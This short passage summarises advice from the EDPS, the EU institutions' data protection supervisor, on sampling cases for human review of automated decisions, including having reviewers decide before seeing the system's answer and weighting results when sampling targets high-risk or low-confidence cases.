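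The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives more specific advice on sampling, though it doesn't present the advice as an interpretation of the law. It considers human oversight meaningful only if the oversight improves decisions and isn't a formality. It suggests that auditors consider whether reviewers should decide before seeing the system's answer, and it asks organisations to be open about how they sample. It also recommends sampling more heavily from cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, though an organisation that does this has to weight the results to account for it.
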